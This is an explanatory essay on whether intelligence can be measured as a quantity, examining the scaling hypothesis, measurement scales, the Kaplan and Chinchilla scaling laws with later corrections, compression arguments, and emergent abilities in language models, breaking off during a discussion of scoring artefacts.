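# Is intelligence a quantity? The scaling hypothesis and the case against measuring cognition in compute, parameters and tokens

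## What it means to call intelligence a quantity

The scaling hypothesis is the claim that general learning methods, when used with larger models, more data and more computing power, are enough to produce greater and eventually general intelligence. It comes from research on neural networks, programs that learn from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Since 2020 the argument over it has mostly been about language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

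People on both sides of that argument tend to speak of intelligence as something that comes in amounts. On this view, each new system will have more of it than the last, and extrapolating from past amounts shows when machines will have as much as people. Length and electric charge are quantities of this kind, but intelligence may not be. The success of large models does not settle the matter, because a thing can get better without any quantity increasing.

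### Parameters, tokens, compute and loss

A language model is, for most purposes, a very long list of adjustable numbers called parameters. Text goes in and comes out as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, the model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A formula measures the error by comparing those probabilities with the token that actually came next, and a learning algorithm shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. This process repeats over billions of tokens.

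The size of the error is called the loss, and lower is better. Researchers report it on text kept out of training, so that a model cannot do well by memorizing. One common unit is bits per character. *The Scaling Hypothesis* (Gwern, 2020), a pseudonymous writer's long essay on OpenAI's GPT-3, describes roughly what a model has learned at each level. Encoding each character takes 8 bits without any information about text. Using the frequencies of letters and spaces brings that down to about 5, and using information about which words exist brings it to 3 or 4. The model's sentences begin to make sense near 2 bits. People doing the same task get close to 0.7.

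Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A standard approximation is 6 × parameters × tokens. For each token, each parameter is used in about two operations, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more per parameter. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and Gwern gives its training compute as 3,640 petaflop/s-days. A petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second for one day, so the total is about 3.1 × 10^23 operations. Dividing by 6 × 175 billion gives about 300 billion tokens of training text.

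The rule multiplies the number of parameters by the amount of training text, so a model with ten times the parameters of another and a tenth of the text gets the same compute figure, though the two would probably perform differently.

Inference compute is the computation a trained model uses to answer. Because the model's parameters are no longer being adjusted, it needs about 2 operations per parameter per token, or some 350 billion for every token that GPT-3 reads or writes. A long answer therefore takes more computation than a short one.

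None of these numbers measures what a model can do. Researchers measure that with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Capability means success on stated tasks, a narrower notion than intelligence, whose definition is disputed. Benchmarks also don't capture everything a model can do. Gwern complained that no one would have expected GPT-3's funny and inventive writing from its raw scores on the standard language tests. He thought its results at learning new tasks from a few examples might have been a hint, but only to someone who already considered that skill important.

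### The scaling hypothesis from Sutton to Altman

The computer scientist Rich Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, draws on seventy years of AI research to argue that building human knowledge into a system helps at first, but progress then flattens. As computation gets cheaper, he writes, methods that can use more of it, chiefly search and learning, overtake the systems built on human knowledge. In chess, the program that beat the world champion Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to build in human understanding of the game. In a speech recognition contest that the American defence research agency DARPA sponsored in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Sutton finds the same pattern in Go, twenty years after chess, and in computer vision.

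This is a claim about which methods work best, and Sutton never proposes compute as a measure of a program's intelligence. He also calls the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex", which is a little hard to reconcile with summarizing a mind in one number, although a simple capacity for learning could in principle produce very complicated contents.

Gwern's strong scaling hypothesis holds that once researchers have a network design that scales, they can simply train ever larger networks and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge, because that behaviour is the easiest way to do well on all the data. On this view, powerful networks are scaled-up weak ones, much as human brains look like scaled-up primate brains. A model that has already learned spelling and grammar can reduce its loss, or prediction error, further only by getting harder things right, for instance that ice cream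 in a freezer does not melt. If it predicted every string as well as a person could, the argument goes, there would be nothing left for it not to understand. Gwern says he could not refute this argument but found it unconvincing until GPT-3, when the approach seemed to work. He contrasts the strong hypothesis with a "weak" one, which he attributes to the laboratory DeepMind, that researchers still have to find the right algorithms piece by piece, though each piece will scale once they have it.

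The most quantitative statement comes from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who wrote in *Three Observations* (Altman, 2025) that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". He lists those resources as chiefly training compute, data and inference compute. On this formula, every tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence. Altman relies on these equal steps later in the post, where he says he believes the economic value of "linearly increasing intelligence" grows faster than exponentially.

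The formula is mathematically loose. Training compute already includes data, by the rule of six, and Altman doesn't say how many operations in answering are equivalent to one in training. A bigger gap is that the scaling laws behind his prediction, which he says hold over many orders of magnitude, are fitted formulas for loss and contain no term for intelligence.

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, divide the hypothesis into a weak and a strong version. The weak version says that loss falls as a power law of compute, L = aC^(−k), where L is the loss, C the compute, and a and k are constants. The strong version says that new cognitive abilities appear, unexpectedly, as the loss falls. An assumption they call the compression hypothesis connects the two. It holds that a model cannot rely on memory to predict text it has never seen, so it has to form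 compact summaries of regularities. Many researchers take those summaries to be something like simulations of whatever produced the text. Some evidence supports a modest form of this. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin cite work on a language model trained on the board game Othello, which built an internal representation of the board and used it to choose moves.

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin consider the weak version easy to test but not very interesting on its own, because nobody would care about loss if it had no connection with ability. People care about the strong version, which they doubt anybody can test in its present form. Gwern uses "strong" and "weak" for a different disagreement, about whether new algorithms are still necessary. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin's distinction is more useful for the question of quantity because it separates prediction error from cognitive ability.

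### Cause, measure and trait

A sentence like Altman's contains at least three claims. The first is causal, that more compute makes models more capable. The second is about measurement, that a model's compute indicates how much intelligence it has. The third is about the trait itself, that intelligence has the structure of a quantity, so that "how much" has an answer.

Hardly anyone doubts that more practice makes people better pianists, but hours at the keyboard are a bad measure of how well they play. Two students with 5,000 hours each can differ enormously because one had a better teacher or spent the time on harder pieces. Playing ability may not be a quantity at all, though the advice to practise is sound either way. If one pianist sight-reads brilliantly but has a dull touch, and another has a fine touch but sight-reads badly, it is hard to see what could make it true that the first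 is better than a third pianist by exactly twice as much as the second is.

A trait can also be a quantity even when the proposed measure of it is poor. A sunflower's height is a quantity, and watering makes the sunflower grow, but litres of water are a poor measure of its height. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin argue similarly that the lack of good measures of machine cognition does not show that there is nothing to measure, since things were hot or cold before anyone had a thermometer.

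A cause can sometimes serve as a measure of its effect. If the pot, the amount of water and the burner stay the same, the amount of gas burned is a decent guide to the water's temperature. It stops being a reliable guide if the pot changes, or once the water boils, because burning more gas no longer raises the temperature. Similarly, compute is most plausible as a measure of intelligence within one family of models that share a design and a kind of training data. Researchers who compare across designs often use effective compute instead, a figure adjusted so that a more efficient method counts as more compute. This adjustment is sensible, but the need for it shows that the raw count of operations is not itself the measure.

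The measurement claim is more demanding under some definitions of measurement than others. The psychologist Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, defined measurement very broadly as the assignment of numerals to objects or events according to rules. By that standard, assigning each model its FLOP count as an intelligence score is enough to measure its intelligence. Michell (1997), in *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology*, keeps the older definition from physics, in which measuring means finding the ratio between an amount of a quantity and a unit of the same quantity. On this definition the trait claim comes first, because someone has to show that an attribute is quantitative before any procedure can count as measuring it. Michell examined 44 books in the psychology library of a European university and found that 39 defined measurement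 on Stevens's pattern and none defined it as physicists do. He thinks this is how psychologists came to overlook the question of whether the attributes they study are quantitative.

### Ranks, Celsius and Kelvin

Stevens's more lasting contribution was a classification of scales by how much their numbers tell. (It has critics: Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object to its use as a guide for statistical software.)

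An ordinal scale gives only order. Examples include finishing places in a race and the Mohs scale of mineral hardness, which runs from 1 to 10. The runner in second place may be a fraction of a second or a minute behind the winner. Any relabelling that keeps the order loses no information, so 1, 2, 3 could be replaced with 1, 50, 51.

On an interval scale, such as Celsius, equal differences in number represent equal differences in the thing measured. The step from 0 to 30 °C equals the step from 30 to 60 °C, and the two steps are also equal in Fahrenheit, where the temperatures are 32, 86 and 140. But 60 °C is not twice as hot as 30 °C, because the Celsius zero is a convention, and in Fahrenheit the second number is no longer double the first. A ratio scale needs a true zero, as the Kelvin scale has. The same two temperatures are about 303 and 333 kelvins, so the higher one is about a tenth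 hotter. Training compute is also on a ratio scale, since zero means no operations.

Stevens classed intelligence tests as ordinal scales that try to approximate interval scales, and saw no need to define zero intelligence. He said that, strictly speaking, averages should not be used with ordinal scales because they assume equal steps, but acknowledged that psychologists often got fruitful results by using them anyway.

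The causal claim requires only an order. "More compute, more capable" is true if larger models keep outperforming smaller ones by any margin. The scale required for the measurement claim depends on what someone wants to infer from the compute figure. Picking the better of two models requires an ordinal scale. Saying that the next generation will improve by as much as the last one did, or that machines are halfway from one named level to another, requires an interval scale. Calling a system twice as intelligent as its predecessor requires a ratio scale, which has a meaningful zero. The trait claim requires at least that differences in intelligence have sizes that can be compared, and in Michell's full sense it requires ratios.

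Altman's formula requires equal steps, which falling loss alone does not establish. If the loss of three models follows a power law in compute with an exponent of −0.1, within the range that Rushing and Gomez-Lavin report for scaling laws, each hundredfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by about 0.63.

| Model | Compute (relative) | Loss | 1 ÷ loss | −log₁₀ of loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
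| A | 1 | 4.00 | 0.25 | −0.60 |
| B | 100 | 2.52 | 0.40 | −0.40 |
| C | 10,000 | 1.59 | 0.63 | −0.20 |

Whether C improved on B by as much as B improved on A depends on the scale. C's improvement was smaller measured by the drop in loss (0.93 against 1.48) and larger measured by the reciprocal (0.23 against 0.15). On the logarithm the two steps are equal, because taking logs of L = aC^(−k) gives −log L = k log C − log a, which rises in a straight line with the log of compute. Altman's formula therefore follows from a scaling law if "intelligence" means minus the log of the loss. But all three columns put the models in the same order, and the loss data cannot show which column, if any, has steps that match steps in intelligence.

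Gwern, a strong supporter of scaling, believes that the last bits of loss a model eliminates reflect the deepest understanding. If so, equal reductions in plain loss do not represent equal gains in understanding. Always getting "he" and "she" right, rather than guessing, lowers a model's loss by less than 0.02 bits per character, while learning early in training that some letters are more common than others lowers it by about 3 bits.

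Altman did write "roughly", in a post about economics, and perhaps he meant only that test results improve by similar steps with each tenfold increase in spending. That claim is reasonable, but it requires the points on the tests to be equal units.

### Could intelligence have the structure of a quantity?

Psychologists had a version of this argument in the nineteenth century. In 1860, Gustav Fechner proposed that the intensity of a sensation rises with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, the same form as Altman's formula. His proposed unit was the smallest difference a person can notice, and he assumed that all such differences were equal increments of sensation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, the physicist Norman Campbell objected that the experiments had only put sensations in order, and that order alone does not justify adding them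 or taking their ratios. The objection applies more strongly to Altman because he names no unit.

A logarithmic law also assumes that intelligence is a quantity, which a sceptic doubts. Larroulet Philippi, in *Is Quantitative Measurement in the Human Sciences Doomed?*, points out that an attribute must already be quantitative to stand in a logarithmic relation to anything. If intelligence is merely ordinal, describing the relation as logarithmic is wrong in the same way as describing it as linear.

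Michell gives five conditions that an attribute must meet to be a continuous quantity. The first is that any two amounts are either equal or differ by a third amount of the same kind. The next two are that parts make up the same whole regardless of their order or grouping. The last two together state that the series of amounts has no gaps. One can check some of these conditions directly with short rods, by laying them end to end and swapping their order. Michell does not demand a direct test for every attribute, and it would be unfair to demand one for intelligence, since nobody can do it for temperature or density either. The evidence that those have additive structure is wholly indirect. He argues that such structure is an empirical hypothesis, which may be false. In a later paper, *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?* (2008), Michell charges that the mainstream of mental testing accepted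 the hypothesis without any serious attempt to test it.

The condition about differences looks like the hardest for intelligence to meet. The French mathematician Jules Tannery raised it against Fechner. He argued that adding one length to another just gives more length, but when a warm object in the hand gets steadily hotter, the feeling eventually changes from heat to pain. Gwern's account of training raises the same worry, because a model learns letter frequencies first, then spelling, then grammar, then how to keep track of who is alive in a story. Measured in bits, these gains are all of one kind. As cognition, though, the gain from learning to spell does not look like a smaller amount of the same thing as the gain from learning to follow a plot.

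That argument rests on how things look, though, and heat once looked unquantifiable too. Medieval followers of Aristotle held that each degree of heat was a different quality, and that putting two hot bodies together does not make a greater heat in the way that joining two lengths makes a greater length. It took several centuries of work on instruments and theory to give temperature a scale. In 1964 the mathematical psychologist Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey showed that one can sometimes establish additive structure without laying anything end to end, by observing how two factors jointly affect a third, as the temperature and pressure of a gas affect its volume. For minds or machines, the obvious two factors would be the test-taker's ability and the task's difficulty.

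Larroulet Philippi concludes that objections like Michell's give optimists about measurement in the human sciences no good reason to give up, because the objections depend on a description of the attribute that optimists need not accept. Michell answers the story of the thermometer by saying that temperature, which people first knew only as a matter of degree, turned out to be a quantity, but it does not follow that all such attributes will. Both points seem right. The history of temperature shows that the trait claim could be true of intelligence, but it is not evidence that the claim is true, and Larroulet Philippi himself leaves the burden of showing that with the optimists.

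## The language-model scaling laws: what falling prediction error shows

Most of the evidence for the scaling hypothesis comes from experiments on loss, a language model's error in predicting the next token. Loss is a quantity, with a unit and a zero. It falls so regularly as models grow that researchers can forecast a large model's loss from small training runs. This makes loss a good starting point for an optimist who has to show that intelligence has the structure of a quantity.

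### The first scaling laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained a range of language models to find out what their loss depends on. Almost all were transformers, the network design that GPT-3 also uses. The training text came from about 20 million documents, taken from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The researchers varied the number of parameters from 768 to 1.5 billion and the amount of text from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. They also varied the network's shape, from deep and narrow to shallow and wide.

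They measured loss in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). If a model gives probability p to the token that actually comes next, its loss on that token is −ln p, and the reported figure is an average over many tokens. A loss of 2 nats means the model typically gives the right token a probability of about e^(−2), or 14 percent.

When only one resource was in short supply, loss followed a power law in that resource.

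| Scarce resource | Fitted law | Effect of doubling the resource |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, N | L = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076 | loss falls by 5% |
| Training tokens, D | L = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095 | loss falls by 6% |
| Compute, C (petaflop/s-days) | L = (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050 | loss falls by 3% |

The compute law assumes that researchers divide the compute in the best way between a larger model and more training.

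A network's shape had little effect on its loss. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3 percent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. Loss also fell in parallel on books and Wikipedia articles, although the training text came from elsewhere. The basic design of the network did affect loss. LSTMs, an older design, matched transformers on tokens near the start of a passage but fell behind on later ones, where there is more preceding text to use.

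Kaplan and colleagues compared their results to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without regard to most details of its molecules. Physicists can explain the gas law from the motion of molecules, but Kaplan and colleagues said they had no solid theory of why their own laws hold. They also noted that the large constants in their formulas depend on how text is split into tokens, and so have no fundamental meaning.

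### How Chinchilla beat a larger model

A laboratory with a fixed compute budget has to choose between a larger model and more text. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that a laboratory with ten times the compute should make its model about 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text. Developers mostly used their compute to train larger models. DeepMind's Gopher has 280 billion parameters and Megatron-Turing NLG has 530 billion, yet both were trained on roughly as much text as the smaller GPT-3.

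Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, checked this advice by training over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best way to split compute between parameters and text using three methods. First, they trained models of fixed sizes for different lengths of time and noted which size had the lowest loss at each level of compute. Second, they held compute at nine fixed levels and varied the size. At each level, loss was lowest at an intermediate size, because smaller models had too few parameters and larger ones used up the compute before they had trained on much text. Third, they fitted a single formula to all the final losses. They found by all three methods that parameters and text should grow at about the same rate, so ten times the compute calls for roughly 3.2 times as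 much of each. This work led to the rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter.

The formula is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss of an ideal predictor. It is above zero because text is partly unpredictable: after "She ordered a", even perfect knowledge of English leaves several drinks and dishes open. A/N^α is the extra loss that comes from having only N parameters, however long the training. B/D^β is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Doubling the parameters shrinks the parameter term by about 21 percent and leaves the other two terms alone, so once that term is small there is little more to gain from it.

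Gopher had reached that point, as the formula shows when applied to Gopher and to Chinchilla, the model Hoffmann and colleagues trained to test their analysis.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Compute (6 × parameters × tokens) | 5.0 × 10^23 | 5.9 × 10^23 |
| E | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| A/N^α | 0.052 | 0.083 |
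| B/D^β | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Predicted loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Having a quarter of Gopher's parameters raises Chinchilla's predicted loss by 0.031, but training on more text lowers it by 0.088. Chinchilla's slightly greater compute does not explain its lower predicted loss. With 1.2 trillion tokens it would have used exactly as much compute as Gopher by the rule of six, and its predicted loss would still be 1.94. As predicted, the real Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a standard collection of texts, though Hoffmann and colleagues warn that its larger training set may have included some of the test text.

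Parameter count therefore ranks these two models in the wrong order, even for text prediction alone. Compute is a somewhat better measure because it is nearly equal for the two models, but it doesn't account for the difference in their loss. It is a reliable measure of loss only among models whose developers were equally good at dividing compute between parameters and training tokens.

### Corrections since 2022

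The 2020 and 2022 results disagree partly because Kaplan and colleagues left embedding parameters, which turn tokens into the numbers a network works on, out of their counts. These parameters make up a larger share of a small model than of a large one, so omitting them distorts the trend. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) attributes the disagreement to this omission and to the small size of the models in the 2020 experiments. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian and colleagues, 2024) identifies a related error in counting the operations in the network's last layer, and a problem with the length of the warmup period at the start of training. Hoffmann and colleagues had instead blamed the way Kaplan and colleagues reduced the size of the parameter adjustments as training went on. That was probably not the main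 cause, because Pearce and Song reproduced the 2022 exponent at small scale without any such reduction.

The Chinchilla formula had errors of its own. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, did not have the original data, so they recovered 240 of the training runs from the positions and colours of the dots in a published graph. The printed constants fit these runs badly. They also implied a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla's own ratio was 20 and Hoffmann and colleagues' other two methods supported that figure. And the error margins were so narrow that they would have required some 600,000 training runs. There were two causes. The paper gave rounded exponents (0.28 in place of 0.2849, which matters when the base is a hundred billion), and the fitting program had stopped before it reached the best fit, as the Chinchilla team later confirmed.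 The refitted formula is

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

and it brings the best ratio back to about 20.

With these constants, Gopher's predicted loss is 2.00 and Chinchilla's is 1.97. The order is the same as before, but the gap has shrunk by about half, from 0.057 to 0.026. The estimated floor E has risen by 0.13, nearly as much as Chinchilla's new distance from it (0.16). Because the better fit changes the distances but not the ranking, a claim that one model improved on another by a certain amount is much less secure than a claim that it improved.

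Later checks have mostly supported the practical advice. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the parameter counts in the 2022 paper are ambiguous by up to 15.2 percent, but the ratio of tokens to parameters came out near 20 under every interpretation. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, showed that the valley method is biased even with perfect data, because it fits a symmetrical curve to valleys that are usually lopsided. On the data for Meta's Llama 3, it overestimates the best amount of text by about 60 percent. This error wastes only about 6.5 percent of the training compute, because loss changes slowly near the bottom of the valley.

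Czech and colleagues also mention that developers of small and medium-sized models now deliberately train on more text than the ratio recommends. The extra training can be worth the expense because a smaller model is cheaper to run. Estimating such a model's loss from its training compute gives a figure that is too low.

### A million times the compute

The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), argues that the scaling laws are evidence of predictable but very poor returns. Kaplan and colleagues' exponent for compute is 0.050. If k is the factor by which compute has to grow to halve the loss, then

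k^(−0.05) = 1/2, so k = 2^20, or about a million.

The original graph shows the same pattern, with loss halving from 6 to 3 as compute rises a millionfold, from 10^−7 to 10^−1 petaflop/s-days. The progress looks steady only because both axes are logarithmic. Ord defines accuracy as the reciprocal of loss, so the required compute grows as the 20th power of accuracy. Algorithms that computer scientists consider practical rarely involve powers above 3. Ord adds that better algorithms reduce the compute needed by a constant factor each year but do not improve the exponent.

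His arithmetic is right, but the figure of a million depends on the zero point from which loss is measured. Kaplan and colleagues' formula has no floor, so the loss it predicts keeps falling toward zero. They knew that this could not continue, and suggested that the distance above the floor would be a more meaningful measure. The Chinchilla formula has a floor of 1.69, so no amount of compute could halve a loss of 3.

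Halving only the part of the loss above the floor takes far less compute. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, refitted the Chinchilla data and found that this part falls as C^(−1/6) when compute is divided well between parameters and tokens. Halving it then takes 2^6, or 64, times the compute. The constants of Hoffmann and colleagues give a factor of about 90, and those of Besiroglu and colleagues about 50. The floor is a more sensible zero point than zero loss, which would require certainty about every next token, and no predictor of ordinary text can reach that. Nobody knows exactly where the floor is, though. Sixty-four times the compute is still a large increase for one halving, so Ord's complaint about diminishing returns still holds, but in a much milder form.

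A second reply, which Ord largely accepts, is that small falls in loss can matter a great deal. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each took about 70 times the compute of the model before. On the 2020 exponent, that would lower the loss by only 19 percent, but he grants that each new model was perceptibly better. The gap between Gopher and Chinchilla is smaller still, with predicted losses of 1.99 and 1.94. That difference raises the typical probability of the right token from 13.6 to 14.4 percent. But the advantage multiplies from token to token, so over a passage of 100 tokens Chinchilla would give the actual text nearly 300 times the probability that Gopher does.

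The two models' benchmark scores differed by much more than their losses:

| Benchmark | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) | 29.5% | 43.6% |
| BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| PIQA (common sense about physical objects) | 81.8% | 81.8% |

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks scaling cannot be worth the money, but it does not support the view that loss measures ability. The same difference in loss went with a gain of 14 points on one test and none on another, and Hoffmann and colleagues report that Chinchilla did slightly worse than Gopher on formal logic and college mathematics. Some of these differences may be chance, and the two models also differed in a few details of training. But if the same small fall in loss can bring a large gain in one ability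 and none in another, equal falls in loss do not represent equal gains in ability. Kaplan and colleagues had left the matter open in 2020. They compared loss to the growth of an economy, which can be perfectly smooth without showing which technologies are behind it.

### From prediction to understanding

In 2023, Ilya Sutskever, then the chief scientist of OpenAI, connected loss to intelligence more directly. In an interview that Rushing and Gomez-Lavin quote, he said that predicting the next token well means "you understand the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". He also linked this idea to compression.

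The lower a language model's loss on a text, the smaller the file a program can compress that text into by using the model's predictions. The program uses −log₂ p bits to encode a token to which the model gave probability p. Chinchilla's predicted loss of 1.94 nats per token is about 2.8 bits, whereas picking one token from a vocabulary of some 32,000 without any predictions takes about 15 bits.

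According to the compression hypothesis, a model makes the file smaller by finding regularities in the text, and the easy ones soon run out. There is no good way to predict the total on a supermarket receipt without adding up the prices, and keeping track of the pieces helps in predicting the next move in a chess game. So, on this view, a model with a low enough loss must contain something like the processes that produced the text, and understanding the text consists in having those processes.

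I find the receipt example hard to dispute as a single case, and researchers have found similar ones, such as the Othello model that represented the board.

The general conclusion is less secure. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin point out that the theory behind it supports at most the claim that a good predictor will be simple in a technical sense, such as being the output of a short computer program. Researchers take an extra step when they infer that the simplest predictor must be a simulation of the world. Critics also dispute whether these kinds of simplicity matter for the mathematical guarantees.

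*From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (Dębowski, 2025) discusses a useful test case, an artificial source of text based on an endless, fixed list of coin flips. Each token names a position on the list and gives the result there, for instance "position 12, heads". The positions come up at random but with very unequal frequencies, following Zipf's law, a regularity of real languages in which the k-th most common word has a frequency of roughly 1/k^a, with a close to 1. A learner cannot predict the flip at a new position, but it can record the result and predict that position correctly from then on.

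Common positions appear earlier than rare ones. After t tokens, the number of different positions seen grows as t^(1/a), so the rate of new ones, and with it the loss above the floor, falls as t^(1/a − 1). If a is 1.25, the exponent is −0.2, and ten times as much text removes about 37 percent of the loss above the floor. This scaling law has the same form as the one for real language models, though the best possible model of this source is a lookup table. One would therefore expect a smooth power law even from a system that only accumulates facts, starting with the most common.

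The toy source does not refute Sutskever, because his argument depends on how low the loss gets, whatever the shape of the curve, and real text, unlike coin flips, has causes that a model can exploit. The match with real models is also rough. An estimate from natural text gives an exponent of 0.2 for data, while Kaplan and colleagues measured 0.095, and Dębowski notes that measured exponents vary widely between studies. But real text contains both arbitrary facts and the products of reasoning, and loss measures both in the same unit. Learning the capitals of obscure provinces could lower a model's loss by as much as learning to add, and we could not tell from the total which the model had learned.

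Liu and Gore argue that the power-law exponents come from general features of the network, such as the function that turns its outputs into probabilities, and depend very little on the statistics of the text. They present this as a hypothesis that needs more testing. It conflicts with the derivation from Zipf's law, but both can explain how loss falls without reference to understanding.

Sutskever's argument is also about predicting "well enough", and it is strongest for a predictor whose error is at the floor. Even if such a predictor would understand everything behind the text, it would not follow that a model halfway to the floor has half that understanding, or that two models at the same distance from the floor understand the same things.

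### Whose loss, on which text

The scaling laws strongly support the claim that more resources cause better prediction, because researchers varied model size and the amount of text themselves, across several orders of magnitude, and loss changed much as the formulas describe. However well the curves fit, loss is hard to use as a measure of intelligence because a model's loss depends on which text it is tested on and how that text is divided into tokens.

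Tokens are the easier problem, because researchers can report bits per byte of text instead of loss per token. The choice of text matters more. Chinchilla has a lower loss than Jurassic-1, a model with 178 billion parameters, on every part of the Pile except a set of mathematics problems and an archive of chat about the Ubuntu operating system. Which model predicts better overall depends on how much weight one gives to mathematics and to Ubuntu, and the scaling laws don't specify those weights. Averages also hide differences within a passage. An LSTM and a smaller transformer could have the same average loss even though the transformer makes better use of earlier text, an ability that seems closer to what people mean by intelligence.

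Losses on different texts mostly move together. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiments, models that improved on web pages improved on books and Wikipedia by nearly the same amount. This is decent evidence that loss tracks something more general than skill with one collection of web pages, just as it counted in favour of the thermometer that thermometers filled with different gases give nearly the same readings. But these losses all measure text prediction, so their agreement cannot show that the general thing is intelligence. Showing that would take tests that score something other than the probability a model assigns to the next token.

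## Emergent abilities: whether more of the same yields something new

Loss falls smoothly as language models grow, but scores on particular tasks sometimes jump. Several successively larger models may do no better than guessing, and then the next one gets a good share of the answers right. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if it "is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models", so nobody could have predicted it simply by extrapolating the smaller models' scores.

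"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" takes the idea that a change in quantity can produce a new kind of behaviour from "More Is Different", a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson. Freezing is an everyday example. Cooling water from 20 to 10 °C just makes it colder, but cooling it by another 15 degrees turns it to ice. Temperature is still a quantity, so a similar jump in language models would not show that intelligence isn't one. But saying only that the water got colder would leave out that it froze, and saying only that a model got more intelligent might leave out a similar change in its behaviour.

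### Jumps in task scores

Wei and colleagues collected their examples from earlier experiments. Many used few-shot prompting, in which the model is given a few solved examples and then a new question, with no further training. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute. Scores then rose sharply at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, the compute used to train the 13-billion-parameter version. Scores for LaMDA, a family of Google models, did the same at about 10^23 FLOP. On the MMLU exam questions, models trained with about 10^22 FLOP scored no better than chance, while models trained with 30 to 50 times as much scored far above it.

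The most useful case for supporters of scaling is Word in Context, a test of word meaning. Even the largest GPT-3 model scored no better than chance on it. Its developers suspected that the network's design or training objective was the cause, and suggested training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM, trained with about eight times as much compute as GPT-3, later scored above chance without that change. This result favours Gwern's strong scaling hypothesis, under which researchers don't need a new algorithm for each new ability.

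The size at which an ability appears varies between model families. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which a 62-billion-parameter PaLM model beat chance while the largest LaMDA and GPT-3 models stayed near it, despite having more parameters and more training compute. They suggest that better training text and differences in design may explain this. Similarly, training LaMDA models to follow instructions made those with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks and helped only at 68 billion, but a different team soon got similar behaviour from an 11-billion-parameter model of another design. Compute may well have caused all these abilities, but the amount used to train a model does not reliably indicate which ones it has.

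### How a scoring rule can produce a jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many of the jumps come from how researchers score answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns a mark only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^10.

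| Chance of getting each token right | Loss per token (nats) | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.41 | 0.89 | 5.9 | 0.0001 |
| 0.64 | 0.45 | 3.6 | 0.01 |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 2.0 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 1.0 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.60 |

The loss roughly halves from each row to the next, so under a simple power law each row needs the same multiple of the previous row's compute. On a test of 100 questions, the first two models would score about 0 and 1, and the other three about 11, 35 and 60. From those scores alone, the ability would seem to have appeared suddenly. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that real errors are not independent, but they found that assuming independence was accurate enough to reproduce the shape of the published curves.

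"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether the scoring method could explain sudden jumps in ability, using GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Under exact marking, which gives credit only for fully correct answers, scores jumped as the models grew. The same answers showed smooth improvement when scored by how many tokens had to be added, deleted or changed to correct them. With many more test questions, even the smallest model beat chance under exact marking, which the shorter test had been too coarse to detect.

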